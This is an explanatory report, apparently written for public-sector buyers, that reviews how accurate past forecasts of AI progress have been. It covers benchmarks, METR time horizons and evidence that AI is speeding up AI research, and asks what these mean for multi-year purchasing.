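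Planners can reasonably assume that in a year agents will handle noticeably longer pieces of office work, at least where someone checks the results. The evidence doesn't justify applying METR's doubling time to a specific job and basing a purchase on the result. An office can get better evidence by choosing about 30 recent jobs, including some that went badly, and having experienced staff mark each new model's attempts without knowing which model produced them. If it uses the same jobs and marking standard for each release, it will learn how good the models are at its own work and how fast they are improving.

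## How accurate have past forecasts been?

An institution that buys a system for several years is relying on a guess about what AI will be able to do in that time. Many published forecasts of AI progress can now be checked because their dates have passed. In 2021 and 2022, forecasters expected AI test scores to rise far more slowly than they did. Forecasts made since late 2024 have often been closer, though some were too high. Forecasts of AI's use and effects have a mixed record. Anthropic's chief executive expected AI to take over programming sooner than it did, while many forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

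### Forecasts of test scores

In December 2022, after GPT-3.5 fell short on the bar exam's multiple-choice part, Bommarito and Katz estimated that a model might pass "within the next 0-18 months" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *In January, ChatGPT Failed The Bar*, 2023). OpenAI announced GPT-4's pass about three months later, on 14 March 2023, which was within the range and roughly six months before its midpoint. But because the range began at zero and came with no probability, only a delay of more than 18 months could have counted against it. Other forecasts were less accurate. Molander's *Just the Beginning* (2023) reports that many people had told Katz that AI would eventually manage the multiple-choice part but never the essays.

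Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a more testable set of forecasts in August 2021. He offered prize money for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks became well known. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that it reached 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters also gave ranges, which showed that they considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

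The MATH forecast was off by about three years, because the same forecasters expected a score just over 50% in June 2025. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected so much. He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. That forecast implied about a one-in-four chance of beating 50.3% even by 2026.

Some of this error was bad luck with the deadline. The model that scored 50.3% came out on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. If the question had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

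The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to AI developments that later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
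|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A careful forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance should see about one in 43 of them happen, so a single surprise proves little. Four surprises are stronger evidence against the forecasts, although they aren't independent, because better models raised all four results. The participants weren't sceptical about all technology, since they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as those machines did.

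Forecasts improved after people saw the 2022 results. Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and both outcomes fell near the middle of his ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranks himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The ranking is provisional because the tournament asked about 2024, not 2023.

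### The survey for 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to predict where several measures of AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a strong human result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
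| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, and one was too high. OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 may have helped some respondents on two of the benchmarks. The model raised the record from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the eventual rise on each. On the other three benchmarks, nearly all the progress came later.

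The respondents were unusual. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A broader panel did worse on a similar question. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

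The panel's forecast was therefore off by almost five years, but the test was very small. A reader noted in a comment under the results that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three.

### A forecast withdrawn too soon?

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey for 2025, published forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January. Her median forecast for METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The longest when she published was 4 hours 49 minutes.

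In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That was half the predicted level, with ten months to go. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

Cotra's first forecast now looks more accurate than her second. In November, METR's tests found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the 24 in her first forecast and far below the 100 in her second. The comparison is inexact because METR used new and harder tasks, and companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. Cotra revised her forecast partly because of the 12-hour estimate, which was very uncertain, but she also had other reasons, such as agents that had written a compiler (a program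 that turns code into a form a computer can run). A planner who revises a forecast after one such uncertain measurement may make it less accurate.

In January, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also invited the public to make predictions for 2026. The survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programming. The predictions run to the end of the year, so nobody can grade them yet.

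### Forecasts of use and effect

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* (2025) described the industry as far below 90%.

Redwood Research tested the more generous reading, that Amodei meant only Anthropic. Seven months after the forecast, it estimated that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams, and perhaps close to that company-wide if the count included single-use scripts. Amodei had said in an interview that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research relied partly on private conversations with staff,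 so outsiders can't check its estimate.

It estimated that the forecast would come true after 9 to 15 months instead of three to six. Anthropic's records show that the share was more than 80% in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei spoke. Those records probably understate AI's part, so the company may have been close to 90% by then. Taken literally, though, the forecast was at least eight months late at the company best placed to fulfil it, and the rest of the industry is still far behind.

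Revenue forecasts, by contrast, were too low. The survey for 2025 asked about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that the survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct figure. Even tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

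Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might come to surpass people, with enough numbers to check against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) conclude from a review of their own work that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, developments the scenario fits into 12 months take about 18 months.

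| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% depends on how the graders combine their results. Counting all 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, and the graders didn't want those to dominate. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), they and Brendan Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly, so some of the increase may come from that change. The largest remaining error was again about public concern, which surveys show grew less than the scenario predicted.

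### Do people underestimate scores and overestimate adoption?

A planner who held this common view of AI forecasting would expect better models but slower change in offices. The table lists forecasts whose error can be expressed as a length of time.

| Made | Forecaster | Event | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind forecasters | 50% on MATH | About June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years early |
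| December 2022 | Bommarito and Katz | Pass on the bar exam's multiple-choice part | By June 2024 | March 2023 | Within the range |
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | At least 8 months late |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 80.9% at the end of 2025 | At least 4 months late |
| Late 2025 | Expert panel | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | End of 2030 | Soon after the survey | Almost 5 years early |
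| January 2026 | Cotra | 24-hour time horizon | December 2026 | 27 hours in November 2026, on new tasks | About a month early |

The conventional wisdom that forecasters underestimate test scores fits the broad groups of forecasters, who did so in 2021, 2022 and 2025, but not the people who follow AI most closely. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, and so was the median respondent in the survey for 2025. Cotra overestimated scores on almost every benchmark in that survey. Planned Obsolescence describes her record for the year as the reverse of the conventional wisdom, because her forecasts were too high on scores and much too low on revenue.

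The second half fits Amodei's forecast but not the revenue forecasts. But revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, because a few firms that run agents all day can push it up while most offices barely use AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. His example is driverless cars, which have to win approval city by city. Rapid revenue growth doesn't refute him, since it is weak evidence of how many institutions have changed the way they work.

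Forecast accuracy may depend more on the kind of task than on whether the forecast is about scores or adoption. In January, Cotra also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She checked them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude models had finished two Pokémon games. It was unclear whether an agent could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far out of reach.

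Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Work at a public institution is often more like logistics than mathematics, because it involves dealing with suppliers, chasing replies and handling changes of plan.

### Which forecasts get checked, and who decides

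Six rows are a small sample, and not a random one, because people remember forecasts that came true early or failed badly. Bommarito and Katz's estimate is well known partly because GPT-4 passed so soon. Few people mention Steinhardt's question about adversarial CIFAR-10, where progress was slower than forecast. This benchmark measures how well image recognition withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. The Forecasting Research Institute could score only 38 of its tournament's 172 questions, because the others had no known outcome yet.

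The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them all, which gives a fairer picture than a selection of forecasts would. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. This 48% success rate is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since obvious predictions are more likely to come true. Still, it suggests that readers shouldn't assume a confident one-year prediction about AI will probably come true, even when it comes from people who follow the field professionally.

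Many verdicts also depend on how a forecast's wording is interpreted. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by the count that the *AI 2027* team used. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, gives the same model 80% and a later one 82%, and therefore calls *AI 2027*'s forecast of 85% remarkably close. The higher figures probably come from letting the models try several times and keep their best answer. Whether Amodei's forecast failed or nearly came true depends on whose code is counted and whether throwaway scripts are included.

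Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that the agents couldn't yet explain the results well enough to write such a paper. She considered the milestone met in spirit.

Questions about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize, show how much can depend on such details. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI has since solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, perhaps a decade before the panel would have thought such a result more likely than not.

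But some panelists had given low numbers because the prize's rules require at least two years between publication and award, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible however good AI became. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof and the AI to have worked independently. The median forecast, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035, which may reflect their expectations about journal publication as much as about AI.

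Readers can misinterpret the percentages in forecasts. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises a question that asked what percentage of the panel would later say that progress by 2030 had been slow, moderate or rapid. An answer of 20% for "slow" means that a fifth of the panelists would choose that description, not that slow progress has a one-in-five chance. The critic also objects that the "slow" scenario already described something close to human-level AI. An institution that cites a forecast in a business case should include the exact question.

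### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the scored questions, which covered climate, weapons and other subjects as well as AI. Both groups clearly beat members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about.

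Taking the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than relying on one person's. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. An office without a statistician can extend the trend, then collect separate estimates from several people before they discuss it, and take the median.

For AI alone, trends have worked well where a long series exists. In January 2026 the best model scored 154 on Epoch AI's index, which was rising by about 15.5 points a year. Extending that line gives 164 by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. (The match may be partly luck, because Epoch AI's scale shifts over time.)

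The main difficulty is choosing which trend to extend, as time horizons show. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. A year later, that would grow to about 16 hours at METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 33 hours at the 131 days METR calculated for the period since 2023. METR's figure in November 2026 was 27 hours. Cotra had started from the slower trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her forecast to 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. In this case, adjusting the trend by judgement gave a more accurate forecast than using the slower trend alone.

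In other cases, extending past trends gave inaccurate forecasts or was barely possible. Respondents who forecast 2025 revenue by extending past growth guessed too low. On the MATH benchmark, there was hardly a trend to extend in 2021 because only a couple of models had results, and nearly all of those results were poor.

In a podcast conversation, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two years, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Cowen seems to have been closer. By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on a benchmark of real-world questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

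*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, whose business is supplying human superforecasters, objects that this compares new AI systems with forecasts people made in 2024. A contest in which people and AI answered the same questions also supports a near tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the professionals individually beat every AI system.

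### Where forecasters stood in 2026

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026, asking when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful desk tasks, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The experts' range was wide, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

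The panel's views on AI's likely impact by 2040 changed only slightly. In summer 2025, the panel first rated that impact on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Over about nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of these participants raised their rating by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

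The panel's short-term forecasts still look too cautious. Panelists predicted what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

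Experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which is five months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or ten months at the old one of seven. At those rates, the horizon would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. A planner could reasonably give the trend more weight than the panel here, because the panel has underestimated this kind of progress before.

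*AI 2027* predicts much faster change than the panel does, but its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s. By August, both medians had moved slightly earlier, and Halstead gave a 60% chance that it would happen by January 2030. That month, the forecasters also clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as technology allows, with no government slowing it down. The dates are therefore conditional, and a planner should expect any such slowdown to push them later.

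Cotra thinks there is about a 10% chance that AI could take over all AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her in January that this seemed high, but by March she again thought it was about right. She thought AI was much more likely to do this within the following three to five years.

Another well-known forecast, the essay *Situational Awareness*, predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. A scorecard also called *Situational Awareness* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that open-source models, which anyone can download and run, would fall behind and fade. That error may matter more to a buyer than the date of AGI, because an institution that believed the prediction in 2024 might have ruled out open-source models, which are still available.

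## Why is it hard to forecast AI's abilities months ahead?

Extending a trend has been about as accurate as any other way of forecasting AI, but a trend leaves out much of what a planner needs to know. Abilities jump when new models arrive, and the trend itself can change. Companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, and an average score doesn't show which jobs a model will be able to do next. Two reasonable forecasts of METR's time horizon differ by less than a factor of two over six months, but by more than a factor of five over 18 months.

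### Jumps between releases

The best available score stays flat until a company releases a better model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists index values by release date. GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 on 7 August 2025. At the trend of about 15.5 points a year, the record should have passed 154 by mid-November, but on 17 November it was only 150.3, four points below the forecast, or about three months of progress. The next day, Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0, making the forecast almost right.

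Measurement error makes the size of a jump uncertain. Epoch AI estimates a score between 151.5 and 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, and between 148.0 and 152.5 for GPT-5 Pro, the previous record-holder. The ranges are wide enough to overlap, so the true jump may have been much smaller or larger than it looked.

It is also hard to tell whether a jump is the start of a faster trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which is based partly on internal benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 in April, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up depends on when the faster period began. If it began with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a 1.9-fold increase. If it began one release later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7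 to 67.4 points a year, a 4.3-fold increase.

Claude Opus 4.7 was then only about one point above the old trend, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anyone who had based their forecast on Mythos Preview would have expected too much of Opus 4.7.

### When the trend bends

Forecasts that extend a past trend go wrong when the causes of that trend change. In 2024 AI companies found a new way to improve their models, and forecasts based on earlier trends became too low. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. A forecast that assumed the old rate would have been about seven index points too low after a year.

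Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. This training follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers track pretraining with a number called the loss, which falls as the predictions improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but not what reinforcement learning will add. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures, using Anthropic's version of the index.

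| Model | Pretraining loss | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have about the same loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is a year's progress at the recent trend. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss had been a useful guide until 2024, but a forecaster who relied on it that year would have missed the change in trend.

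### Models that outsiders can't see

Public scores also lag behind what AI companies have already built. METR's study of Anthropic dated each model from the day most of the company's staff could use it, so that it could include models Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding the newer internal models makes that explanation less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

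Even buyers who know how an unreleased model scored on a test can't easily predict when, or whether, a similar product will go on sale. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suggests that Anthropic may have held it back because it was too specialised, because it was too dangerous, or because it would help competitors.

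Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see this work. It proposes reporting how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Forecasters would get earlier warning if other companies also published these figures.

### Average scores and particular jobs

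Even a correct forecast of an average score may not help an office decide what to automate. Suppose the office automates a job only when a model handles at least 90% of that job's test cases correctly. The table shows a current model and two possible successors.

| Job | Current model | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Checking forms | 80% | 90% | 80% |
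| Scheduling visits | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Answering complaints | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Reading site plans | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 60% | 70% | 70% |

A forecast that the average would reach 70% is exactly right for both successors, but the office can hand over letters and forms only if it gets A. It can't hand over anything to B, even though B is hugely improved at reading site plans. The average also depends on which jobs the office chose to test.

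### Six months ahead and 18 months ahead

Uncertainty about the doubling time matters more the further ahead a planner looks. The formula for extending a time horizon is:

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

The table starts from METR's latest 50% horizon of 27 hours and uses its newest and oldest estimates of the doubling time.

| Months ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
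|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 | 270 hours | 89 hours | 3.1 |
| 18 | 860 hours | 160 hours | 5.4 |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours | 9.4 |

In 40-hour working weeks, the two forecasts for six months ahead are about one week and two weeks. For 18 months ahead, they are four weeks and about five months. The ratio between the two forecasts doubles roughly every 7.4 months.

An error in the starting figure, by contrast, changes every forecast by the same factor. If the true horizon today is 54 hours rather than 27, every number in the table is too low by a factor of two. That error would matter slightly more than the choice of doubling time at six months, but much less at 18 months. Better tests of today's models therefore help most with short-term plans, because long-term plans depend on a growth rate that nobody can know in advance.

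For a purchase with an 18-month lead time, a specification written now has to suit either an AI agent that can complete a month-long software project about half the time or one that can complete a five-month project equally often. The two would probably need different supervision and leave different work for staff. A planner can decide early on what both would need, such as secure access to records, and decide later which jobs to hand over.

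It may help planners to forecast when AI will reach a given level, instead of what level it will reach by a given date. Horizons would reach 160 hours after about nine months with the shorter doubling time, and after 18 months with the longer one. Planners could then prepare for a range of dates instead of a fivefold range of abilities. These figures apply only to the kind of task METR uses. They may also become impossible to check, because timing one 860-hour task would mean paying someone to work on it for five months.

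### Why progress may speed up

AI can help build its own successors, which could make doubling times shorter still. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining this, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, staffing and computing power. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

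METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Eighteen months at 1.3 times the old rate would bring as much progress as Anthropic used to make in about two years. At twice the old rate, it would bring three years' worth, and at three times, four and a half.

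METR's estimate of 1.9 times comes from Anthropic's version of the index, which was the main evidence METR could publish. Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, and that METR's team was not unanimous.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A buyer who can choose any supplier should probably give the 1.4 more weight, because it covers the whole market.

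METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speed-up. Its staff guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check that reasoning because Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that finding is hard to weigh without the missing details.

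METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, argues that the speed-up could compound, because better AI would make researchers faster and they would then build better AI sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require improving them two to three times as fast.

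Better algorithms require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

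If this help keeps growing, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. But the rising difficulty of finding new ideas also works against her conclusion, because AI has to help researchers more and more just to maintain the faster pace, and even more than that to increase it.

### What has driven recent gains

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Progress in algorithms is harder to forecast than growth in computing power, which forecasters can track through spending and data centre construction. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. The largest training runs had probably passed that level the year before, so new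 models can improve greatly without record amounts of computing power.

Kaplan's account means that the size of training runs is a poor guide to the next model's abilities. It doesn't mean that progress would continue unchanged if companies stopped buying chips. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test ideas. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, adds that progress may speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

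### Why progress may slow down

Companies can't increase their spending at the present rate for long. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. If spending continued to quadruple every year, it would reach an annual rate of $640 billion in late 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion in late 2029. New data centres also need chips and electricity, and new power supplies can take years to build.

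Slower spending could also weaken the acceleration that METR found. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers faster. This is different from the power used to train finished models, which METR ruled out as the cause. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

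software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour, whether from people or AI. If the company also doubles its research computing power, twice the labour is enough. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, while METR puts it at 80%. Tadepalli's argument doesn't settle the question, because it relies on Anthropic's incentives and METR saw internal data that outsiders can't see. But if Tadepalli is right, the faster pace depends more on spending than METR's figure implies.

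Reinforcement learning may also bring smaller gains as companies use more of it. If it takes 1% of a model's training budget, a company can use ten times as much and raise the total cost by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, using ten times as much makes the total 5.5 times as large. Some forecasters therefore expected time horizons to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. There is no sign of that yet in METR's November estimate of 3.6 months, although the slowdown could still come in 2027.

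Some algorithms help only when training runs are large, so a slowdown in computing power could also slow progress in algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the invented example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Davidson expects the effect to be minor, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, which is too little time for training runs to grow much.

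Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that is hard to score, so such work could hold back both AI research and the offices that use AI. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weak results on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

Readers discussing an essay by Kwa point out that speeding up one part of a job also has a limited effect on total output. If programmers spend half their time coding, and AI does only the coding, they can at most double their output, however fast the AI is. An office where half the work is meetings and phone calls would face the same limit until AI could help with those too.

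The arguments for a slowdown are plausible, but most concern limits that companies have not yet reached. The evidence for a speed-up comes from progress that has already happened, though mainly at one company and on tasks with clear answers. For the next six months, a planner should probably expect software abilities to keep growing at close to the recent rate. Over 18 months or more, growth could realistically return to the seven-month doubling time.

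### What can be forecast over six months

| Quantity | Six-month forecast | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' spending on computing power | Fairly reliable | Sudden changes in funding |
| Time horizon on software tasks | About 50 to 90 hours, if today's 27 is right | Uncertainty about today's figure |
| Best score on a broad index | Roughly 8 to 14 points higher | One release can add several points |
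| Release dates and the leading company | Unreliable | Companies choose when to release |
| Performance on work that needs judgement | Unreliable beyond likely improvement | Few measurements over time |
| Whether AI can do a particular office job | Unreliable without local tests | Average scores hide differences between jobs |

The range for the index comes from extending two trends, the old one of 15.5 points a year and the faster one of 28.8 points a year that Anthropic measured on its own version of the index.

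An office's own test results can improve the last forecast. If successive models have scored 60%, 75% and 85% on its old cases, the next may well reach 90%. A single score of 85% is much weaker evidence, because the models may have stopped improving at that job a year ago.

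## How long does public purchasing take, and what changes meanwhile?

A public body can easily take 18 months to go from stating its need for a large AI system to having one that staff can use. Most of the steps in between exist for good reasons, but many AI models don't stay on sale that long. By the end, the buyer may have a specification, test results, a price and a security approval for a model that its developer no longer offers.

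### What each stage protects

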